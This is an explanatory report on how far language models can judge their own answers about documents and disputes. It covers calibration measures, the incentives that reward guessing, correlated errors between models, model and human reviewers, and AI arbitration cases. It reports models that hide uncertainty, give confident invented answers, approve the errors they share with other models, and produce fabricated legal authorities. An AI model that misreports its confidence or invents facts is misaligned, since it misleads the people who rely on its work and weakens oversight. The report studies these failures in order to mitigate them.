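None of these experiments produced a verdict that real parties had to obey. The University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture suggests that models could be adopted first in private arbitration, where platforms such as the American Arbitration Association's are meant to deliver faster and much cheaper decisions. The tests so far are a limited guide to how such platforms will perform, because in all of them someone had already organised the facts in an examination paper, a researcher's script or a summary of a published decision. The file in a real dispute might have letters missing, and it might include misleading photographs and arguments that a party wrote to persuade a model.

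A platform's own figures could also make its decisions look better than they are. If only 2% of losing parties appeal, the other 98% may have accepted that they were wrong, or they may have decided that a $400 claim wasn't worth another month of effort. The platform could learn more by sending a random sample of its disputes to human arbitrators who had not seen the model's verdicts. It could then publish how often the arbitrators agreed with the model, corrected for chance (kappa) and broken down by type of party. Two arbitrators would need to decide some of the disputes independently, because without knowing how often humans agree with each other, nobody could tell whether a kappa of 0.5 between model and arbitrator was good or bad.

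## Do models know when their answers about a document are wrong?

The evidence so far suggests that models can detect their own wrong answers about a document only to a limited extent. In the most direct test, four small models answered questions from retrieved passages and rated their confidence. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average, and it was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Special training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by between a quarter and two-fifths.

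If a model's confidence were low whenever it was wrong about the supply contract, a reviewer could check only its low-confidence answers against the clauses.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is would be to ask it to add a percentage to each answer, which works with any chat service. But the model generates the percentage in the same way as the rest of its reply, so if it answers "12 January, 95% sure", both the date and the percentage can be wrong.

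A user can also read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Multiplying them all together would make every long answer look doubtful, so researchers usually take an average. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use the geometric mean:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

An average can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model answers the question about the delivery date in a ten-token sentence. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the day has only 0.50, the formula still gives a confidence of 92%. The formula can also understate confidence. If a model splits its probability between "3 March" and "March 3", each version gets a lower score even though both give the same date.

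Users of closed models often can't see these probabilities, and later training can make them less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after the initial training, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers.

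The remaining method is to ask the same question several times at a temperature above zero, group the answers by meaning, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. For a two-sided verdict this is the same calculation as stability, so a 14 to 6 split gives a confidence of 70%. Twenty answers cost twenty times as much as one. If all 20 repeat the same mistake, the confidence is still 100%.

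These methods all measure how strongly the model favours an answer, without comparing the answer with the contract. They are useful only if the model tends to favour right answers more strongly than wrong ones.

### Semantic entropy and temperature

The share in the largest group says nothing about how the other answers are spread. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, takes all the groups into account. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "3 March" and "the third of March" count as one answer. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

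semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, 1 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2 when they split evenly among four. A 14-to-6 split gives 0.88.

Because the method relies on random sampling, the result depends on the temperature. Suppose a model gives one verdict a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3 at a temperature of 1, and each verdict is a single token. The formula for temperature then gives these values:

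| Temperature | Probability of the likelier verdict | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same contract and model. If a firm sent a lawyer every case with an entropy above 0.5, the lawyer would see this contract at a temperature of 0.5 but not at 0.25.

Longer answers can produce a worse result. In the earlier example of the missing discount, where the possible answers were the correct one and three invented ones, the semantic entropy at a temperature of 1 is 1.90, which is a clear warning. As the temperature approaches zero, a model that answers in sentences gives the invented 5% discount every time, so the entropy falls to zero and the answer looks certain. At very high temperatures, answers start to differ even where the contract is clear, so the entropy gives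 a false warning.

A firm that uses semantic entropy should therefore choose its cut-off using contracts with known answers, and keep the temperature the same afterwards. It also needs enough samples. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, five samples will all agree 17% of the time.

### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and works out the gap in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

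ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about contracts, states 90% confidence every time, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one confidence bin, where stated confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the model that states 90% for everything gets this score.

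A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers well. Suppose another model also gets 70 of the 100 questions right, but its stated confidence is 99% for each right answer and 91% for each wrong one. Its average confidence is 96.6%, so its ECE is about 0.27, which is worse than 0.20. But its AUROC is 1. A reviewer who checked only the answers below 95% would read 30 answers and find all 30 mistakes. If the model's stated confidence were 70% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the reviewer choose which answers to check.

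Poor calibration is also easier to correct than poor ranking. Yeh and colleagues use a standard method called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to a set of answers already marked right or wrong, then uses them to convert each raw confidence into a more realistic one. As long as accuracy rises with confidence, this keeps the answers in the same order, so it can lower an inflated 99% to 80% but can't correct cases where a wrong answer has a higher confidence than a right one.

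### Confidence with retrieved passages

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence that models state in retrieval-augmented generation. They tested four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, two of them trained for reasoning, on four public question sets. A search step gave each model three Wikipedia passages, and the model replied with an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

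The average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 and the average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the model and the search method. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that treats an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

Good calibration often didn't go with good ranking of right answers above wrong ones. On one set of factual questions, a reasoning model based on Llama had an ECE of 0.49 but a fairly useful AUROC of 0.75. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a much better ECE of 0.21, but its AUROC was 0.49, so its confidence was no guide to which answers were right. Guessing is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, which leaves less room for a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

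The scoring may have exaggerated the gap a little. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer after standard tidying of the text. A correct answer in different words could therefore count as wrong, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

To test how unhelpful passages affect confidence, the researchers gave two of the models a passage that supported the right answer, then added two unhelpful passages written by another model. The table shows the average changes on two sets of questions, first for Llama 3.1 8B and then for the reasoning model based on Llama.

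| Passages added | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the right answer | Up 31.6% and 35.1% | Down 9.1% and 16.1% | About the same |
| On the topic, but without the answer | Up | Down 4.6% and 10.7% | Higher |
| Unrelated | Up moderately | Down 8.6% and 15.7% | Higher |

When two passages contradicted a third, the models chose an answer and stayed about as confident as before, although a careful reader should become less sure. This matters in disputes because each side writes its own account of events, so the file almost certainly contains contradictions. If the buyer writes that the supplier refused to look for a replacement factory, and the supplier writes that it found one in nine days, a model might report either version with 90% confidence.

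The models became more confident when given the unrelated passages. This fits Rashtchian and Juan's suggestion that supplied text makes a model more confident even when the text doesn't contain the answer. A firm that adds whole folders of correspondence to be safe may therefore get answers that are more confident but no better.

Liu and colleagues tested only four small open models, so an ECE of 0.4 is not an estimate for a leading model. The questions had short answers, and none concerned contracts. The direction of the changes is more useful to a firm, which can test for the same pattern by adding contradictory and irrelevant pages to its own files.

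### How much training repairs

Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with training based on three rules. If the passages contradict one another, the model should rely on what it learned in its original training. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should also rely on its original training.

Each model produced many replies to a set of questions, and in each reply it first judged whether the passages could answer the question. The researchers kept replies in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed the rules. Among these, they preferred those with confidence closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. They then trained each model on about 2,000 of its own best replies.

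The researchers compared this training with several methods that need less computation, including versions of the three ways to obtain a confidence score. The table averages the results over all four models and four sets of questions. The researchers assembled the passages for this test themselves and deliberately included noise.

| Method | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
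| Ask for a percentage | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Ask three times and average the percentages for the most common answer | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Ask whether the answer is true and read the probability of "True" | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Put the three rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Train on answers and percentages alone | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Train on full replies that follow the rules | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The full training reduced calibration error by about 27%. With passages from a real search system, it reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 39%, from 0.49 to 0.30. The remaining error was above 0.25 in both cases. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in three of the four models, so worse answers don't generally explain the better calibration.

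Asking three times and averaging the stated percentages barely helped, but three samples are very few, and this method didn't measure agreement. Reading the probability of "True" gave the worst results. Putting the rules in the prompt gave about half the improvement in ECE without any training, so it might be worth trying with a closed model. But it made the ranking slightly worse, and a reviewer who uses confidence to decide what to check needs a good ranking more than a low ECE.

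The rules also fit private documents poorly. A model's original training may well resolve a disagreement between two websites about the height of a mountain, but it can't establish when a supplier's goods arrived. If two letters give different dates, the model should report both and lower its confidence, and if no document gives a date, it should abstain. A model that learned to answer from its own knowledge whenever the passages didn't settle a question would be more likely to fabricate an answer in a contract review, even if its confidence percentages were accurate.

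### An earlier medical study

In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant text can raise a model's confidence. They tested nine models on 2,206 four-option medical questions and used the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence. Some prompts included an explanation supporting the right answer, and others included three documents from unrelated questions.

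The results for Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, show the problem most clearly. The ranges cover three positions of the documents within the prompt.

| Documents | Accuracy | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Supporting explanation | 86–88% | 0.97–0.98 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Three unrelated documents | 39–52% | 0.87–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 |

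Unrelated documents raised Phi-3.5's confidence in its wrong answers from 0.51 to at least 0.80 without making it more accurate. Even when the model was given a supporting explanation, its confidence in the answers it still got wrong was above 0.80.

Qwen2.5 14B's confidence in its wrong answers hardly changed when it received unrelated documents. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that such documents rarely raise confidence, which fits most of the models but not Phi-3.5.

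Token probabilities can also fail as a measure of confidence. Llama 3.1 70B answered 59% of the questions correctly without documents but only 21% with them, even when the documents explained the right answer. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The model's probabilities were nearly even across the four options, so the prompt format probably didn't suit it. The study tested nine models, all now old, and did not let them reason before answering.

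### Questions without a document

Tests of recalled facts include newer models, but their results need to be kept separate from results on documents, because a model may judge its memory better or worse than its reading of a contract.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), researchers asked five models questions that didn't specify whom or what they were about. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. When they guessed instead, they didn't flag it. Their unprompted expressions of doubt separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance (AUROC close to 0.5), so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have gained almost nothing.

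*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports somewhat better results for stated confidence on questions that compare two candidates. Models were usually less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, but their confidence in wrong answers often remained high. For a DeepSeek model on a low reasoning setting, average confidence was nearly identical for right and wrong answers. Some of this model's right answers may also have been lucky, since in only 62% of those cases did it also answer questions about both underlying facts correctly.

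*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 research by Kadavath and colleagues that found larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Models may therefore have useful information about their own uncertainty that doesn't show in the wording of their replies.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that developers' tests encourage models to hide uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a model with only a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it abstains.

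Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but perhaps less than it gives a fair-quality answer that contains a hallucination. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a method that makes a model abstain more can seem to make the model worse.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on a test of factual recall. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked o4-mini higher.

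The theory also covers initial training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will invent at least 20% of birthdays before any further training. This part of the theory has little bearing on contract review, where the document supplies the facts. The argument about grading applies, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining also rewards a guess when the search step finds no answer.

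The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. A tester chooses a threshold *t*, gives one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above the threshold.

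The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is an error. Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right that the supply contract limits the supplier's liability. With a penalty of 3, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 9, the expected score is −1, so it should abstain.

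The journal version tests this on 4,326 factual questions without documents, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right, but fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were right.

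The experiment also tested whether a simple safeguard would raise scores under the new grading. The safeguard made a model abstain when two of its answers disagreed. It reduced errors, but under ordinary grading it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score.

### Objections to the incentive account

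Even if models are rewarded for guessing, that may not be the main reason they guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, inability to retrieve a fact and a reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them experimentally. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training and found that they abstained less afterward. This suggests that the reward contributes to guessing, but the training also changed other things.

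According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. A model could therefore learn to sound sure even if every public test penalised errors. If so, developers would have to change how people rate answers as well as how tests score them.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* replies that hallucinations are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both claims can be true, because a model that always abstained would never hallucinate but would also be useless.

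The remedy also depends on the model estimating *p* well enough. A model that is 95% confident in everything will answer every question at a threshold of 90%. Penalties give developers a reason to improve the estimate, but not a method for doing so. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that improving it is hard, at least in small models with noisy passages.

A single penalty also treats all errors alike, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model would lose the same number of points for misspelling a subcontractor's name as for missing a limit on liability. Their theory also doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, such as which delivery date the parties meant. Penalizing wrong answers about "reasonable efforts" would also require agreement on which answers are right.

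### How readers respond to confident wording

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead readers if its explanations sound more certain than the confidence percentages it gives. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging which answers to trust.

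The experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions instead of legal disputes, but a similar problem could arise in contract review. If a model invents a discount, three paragraphs defending it may persuade a clerk more than a one-line answer would, even though nothing in the contract supports the discount.

A percentage beside each answer may not solve this, because people find numerical probabilities hard to use. Words such as "probably" are more natural, but readers interpret them differently. Yeh and colleagues therefore treat a hedged sentence as having a range of perceived probabilities. Readers might take two phrases to mean 70% on average, but agree much more closely about one than the other.

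Their system estimates the confidence in an answer, corrects it with Platt scaling, and looks up phrases that convey roughly the corrected confidence. Another model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. If the corrected confidence were 60%, "The supplier must pay interest" might become "The supplier probably has to pay interest".

The researchers tested five open-weight models on three question sets, of which only SQuAD 2.0 supplied a passage to read. On SQuAD 2.0, the system reduced the calibration error of the wording by an average of 43% when it started from the confidence of the original wording, 51% when it started from token probabilities, and 59% when it started from agreement among 20 sampled answers. The reductions fell to 21%, 39% and 31% when the correction came from a multiple-choice test instead. A firm would therefore do better to fit the correction to marked answers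 about its own documents.

The system also did better than telling the model to hedge. Three small models estimated how confident each answer sounded, and the researchers checked those models against an earlier set of human ratings. No one tested the rewritten answers on human readers, so it is still unclear whether a clerk who reads "probably" would check the contract.

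## Do repeated runs, other models or human reviewers catch the errors?

Repeated runs, a second model and a human reviewer catch different errors, and some errors get past all three. Running the same model again exposes answers that change by chance, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Another model might avoid that mistake, although different models often give the same wrong answer. A person who reads the whole file could catch both kinds of error, but lawyers and at least one arbitrator have signed documents that rely on invented cases.

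### A vote among five runs

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one in 70% of runs. A firm asks five times and takes the answer that appears at least three times. The chance of exactly three right answers is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%, because there are ten ways to choose which three runs are right. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36%, and the chance of five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Together, these give the majority answer an 84% chance of being right, so voting cuts the error rate from 30% to 16%.

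If the model is right in only 40% of runs, the same calculation gives the vote a 32% chance of being right, so voting makes a wrong answer more likely. Extra runs strengthen both effects.

| Question | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is usually right | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| The model is usually wrong | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 55% | 58% | 57% |

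Voting hardly changes the average accuracy in this example, but it changes the accuracy on individual questions a lot. With enough runs, the vote would always be right on the first kind of question and always wrong on the second, so the average accuracy would be 50%, which is worse than a single run.

Voting across repeated runs could not have helped Claude 3.5 much on the split appeals. The model gave the same verdict in all twenty runs on 447 of the 500 questions, so voting could not have changed those results, yet its verdicts matched the courts' only about half the time.

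A majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more repeatable, even when nobody can say which verdict is right. If a model finds for the supplier in 70% of runs, two single runs agree 58% of the time, while two separate votes of five runs each agree 73% of the time. However, the model has to read the file five times for each vote, which for a 300-page file takes about a million tokens instead of 200,000.

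Disagreement among the answers can be more useful than the most common answer. If the firm sends a case to a lawyer whenever the five runs disagree, it will send this case 83% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reduced errors with a similar safeguard, which made a model abstain when two of its answers differed. But if a model invents a 5% discount in 95% of runs, all five runs will contain it 77% of the time, and the lawyer then won't see the case.

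The vote needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the five answers will be nearly the same. The result also depends on how the counting program groups the answers. In the earlier example of the missing discount, the model gave "no discount" a probability of 0.40 and three different invented discounts a combined probability of 0.60. In a large vote, "no discount" wins if the program counts each answer separately, but "discount" wins if the program first sorts the answers into "discount" and "no discount".

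A firm can also vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as whose letter comes first in the file. If the model favours whichever letter comes first, its verdicts will then differ between runs, so someone can notice an error that would otherwise be consistent.

### When two models are wrong together

Suppose two models each answer 10% of a firm's questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If *p* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions, then

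chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

Suppose two models each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a lawyer checks every answer on which they disagree. If the errors are independent, the second model repeats 10 of the first model's errors and disagrees with the other 90. It also wrongly disagrees with 90 of the first model's correct answers, so the lawyer reads 180 answers to find 90 errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the lawyer reads 90 answers, finds 45 of the first model's errors and misses the other 55.

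Adding more models doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose that on half the questions, the models are either all right or all wrong, and on the other half their errors are independent. If each model still errs 10% of the time on both halves, the errors of any two models have the same 0.5 correlation. A majority of three models is then wrong on 6.4% of questions, compared with 2.8% if all their errors were independent. Even a panel of a thousand models would be wrong on about 5%, because they would all still be wrong on 10% of the first half.

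### How often models share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. They counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

One set of results covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the three wrong options. In the other set, which covered 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between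 them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who get a question wrong also tend to pick the most tempting option. Some of the agreement could also come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens, so it isn't the kind of correlation used in the formula. It does suggest that when two models both give the wrong delivery date, they may well give the same one, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the error.

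Kim and colleagues' other experiment is closer to judging documents. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure may be too high, because an unusually harsh human rating would make all the models seem too generous.

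Choosing a second model from another company reduces shared errors, but by varying amounts. On the ten-option questions, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for differences such as accuracy. On the four-option questions, the gap was about 2 points. In all three datasets, more accurate models had more similar errors, so a firm that picks the two best models available may find that their errors overlap more than it expects.

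Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as similar.

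Both studies date from 2025 and rely mainly on exam questions, so the correlation between two current models' errors when reading a contract could be higher or lower. A firm can measure it by marking both models' answers to a few hundred questions about its own documents. The studies' findings fit the earlier results on disputes, where leading models agreed with one another far more than with courts or experts.

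### What a model approves as a reviewer

A second model can read the first model's answer and accept or reject it, instead of answering the question separately. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The reviewing model made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because it approved the errors it shared with them. The overestimate was often larger when both models came from the same company. The reviewing model also underrated models better than itself, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong, so a cheap model is a poor reviewer for an expensive one.

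Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against Llama's 51%).

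These reviewers had no document to check. The comparison of model judges and human raters on FACTS Grounding is closer to contract review, since the responses had to be based on a supplied document. GPT-5 missed about a third of the responses that the humans rejected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half. Most of the responses that GPT-5 rejected were ones the humans had accepted. A firm could still find GPT-5 useful if a lawyer checked every response it rejected, but the firm couldn't treat GPT-5's approval as proof that a response was sound.

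A reviewer with a narrow task may do better than one that gives a general opinion. For each claim about the supply contract, the program could require a quotation and a clause number, and an ordinary text search could check that the quotation appears in that clause. Because the search doesn't rely on a model, it would expose an invented discount clause even if both models had accepted it. But it would also accept a real clause that the model had misunderstood, and it couldn't find a clause that both models had missed.

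### What a human reviewer has to do

How hard a draft is to check depends on the kind of error. A reviewer can look up a date or a court decision in minutes, but has to read the whole contract to rule out an invented clause. Checking the verdict on reasonable efforts requires weighing the evidence again, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

The draft can also influence the person checking it. People trust longer explanations more, even when the extra length adds no accuracy, and the Polish examiners admitted that the models' failed judgments looked sound at first glance. The examiners found the errors because they were specialists who marked each part against official criteria. A busy lawyer skimming the same text for anything odd might approve it.

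Recent court cases show that a signature on a document doesn't prove that anyone checked it. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes several US cases from 2026. A federal appeals court fined two lawyers after it found at least two dozen invented citations across three appeals. In Kansas, a court sanctioned all five lawyers on a case because two briefs contained at least eleven errors from unverified AI output. Another court sanctioned a supervising partner who had never read the brief his associate prepared.

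These cases can't show how often human review fails, because nobody hears about the invented citations that lawyers removed before filing. The Kansas case shows that more reviewers don't always do more checking. Five people can each assume that one of the others has looked up the cited cases. Their failures are then correlated because they share a cause, as the failures of two similar models do.

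A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts. *Better Call CLAUSE* tested models this way, and the method also works on people. If a firm plants 50 errors and its lawyers find 40, they catch about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. If 10% of the model's drafts are wrong and the lawyers catch real errors at the same rate, 2% of the final documents will still be wrong. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, though, because a model's errors tend to look plausible. The test should therefore include missing facts and weak reasoning as well as wrong dates.

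Reviewers would also judge more independently if they were asked to write down a provisional answer before reading the draft. This takes more time, but reviews usually mix together whether the draft sounds convincing and whether the reviewer would have reached the same result, and writing an answer first separates the two questions.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private arbitrations, has built human review into a product that drafts decisions. In its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association opened the system to construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide without hearing witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026),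 the association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, and a case goes through these steps:

1. The claimant uploads its exhibits and legal authorities, and the system writes descriptions that the claimant can edit. The respondent then files its side.
2. The parties confirm a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. The association assigns a human arbitrator, and the parties can accept or object.
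3. The system summarises the case, and the parties check the summary and comment on it.
4. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then confirms the structure of the legal analysis.
5. The system analyses the dispute and drafts an award.
6. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the result, makes any changes, and issues the award.

The association adds in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the draft cites the record, which should make its factual claims easier to check.

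The third step is a good check on grounding because the parties know the facts, and each has a reason to object if the summary leaves out a letter that helps its case. In the supply dispute, the supplier would probably notice if the summary omitted the replacement factory. But this check depends on the parties' skill, and a small supplier without a lawyer might not realise which omission matters. The parties also comment before the system drafts the award, so if the draft gives too little weight to the flood or favours claimants, only the arbitrator can correct it before it becomes final.

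In answers published by ACR-GNY, the New York chapter of the Association for Conflict Resolution, a contact at the arbitration association confirmed that the human arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting the system's mistakes. But this doesn't show how many mistakes the arbitrator will find.

Based on its own early testing, the association claims that the system cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25% compared with ordinary documents-only cases. The law firm Akin Gump, in *International Arbitration*, reports a projection that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40% to 50%. That projection may describe a best case, since Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, presents 20% to 25% as the starting point for time savings in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

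Some of the savings may come from low-risk tasks, such as sorting exhibits and preparing timelines. If they come from the arbitrator reading less of the file, they weaken the main safeguard, because a person who reads only the draft and its citations can't see what the draft left out. The published savings don't separate these two sources.

The announcement mentions that the association tested the system's accuracy but gives no results. It would help to know how often arbitrators changed a draft's outcome, although a low rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators rarely questioned them. Other arbitrators could decide some of the same cases without seeing the drafts, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

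Quinn Emanuel reports that the system had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. No later award seems to have made the news, but arbitration is usually private, so there could have been one. Also in March 2026, the association introduced the Resolution Simulator, which makes a non-binding prediction of the outcome from one party's submission. Its predictions call for more caution than an award, because the other party isn't there to correct the facts.

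### An award that relied on invented authorities

The Quebec Superior Court's judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) shows what can happen when an arbitrator uses a model without such a procedure. According to the judgment, Osman, a company that provides accommodation for adults in care, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for the period between August 2019, when the two signed their agreements, and July 2022, when the first resident arrived.

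The agreements gave Osman 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021, and the association representing Osman sent the notice on 1 August 2024. Osman and its association argued that the deadline was invalid because Quebec law doesn't let parties agree on their own limitation periods. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

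The arbitrator cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award to support his view of the deadline, but none of them exists. They were the only authorities he cited in his own reasoning, as the others appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments. The reference numbers of the court decisions lead to unrelated cases. A real decision has a number similar to the award's, but it concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, while the arbitrator had cited the award as an example of a deadline in a contract.

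On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The parties had agreed that an arbitrator they chose would decide the case himself, and Sheehan annulled the award because they did not receive that procedure, not because the result was wrong. Quebec courts can't annul an award for a legal error, and he noted that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a contractual notice period of 120 days in a construction case.

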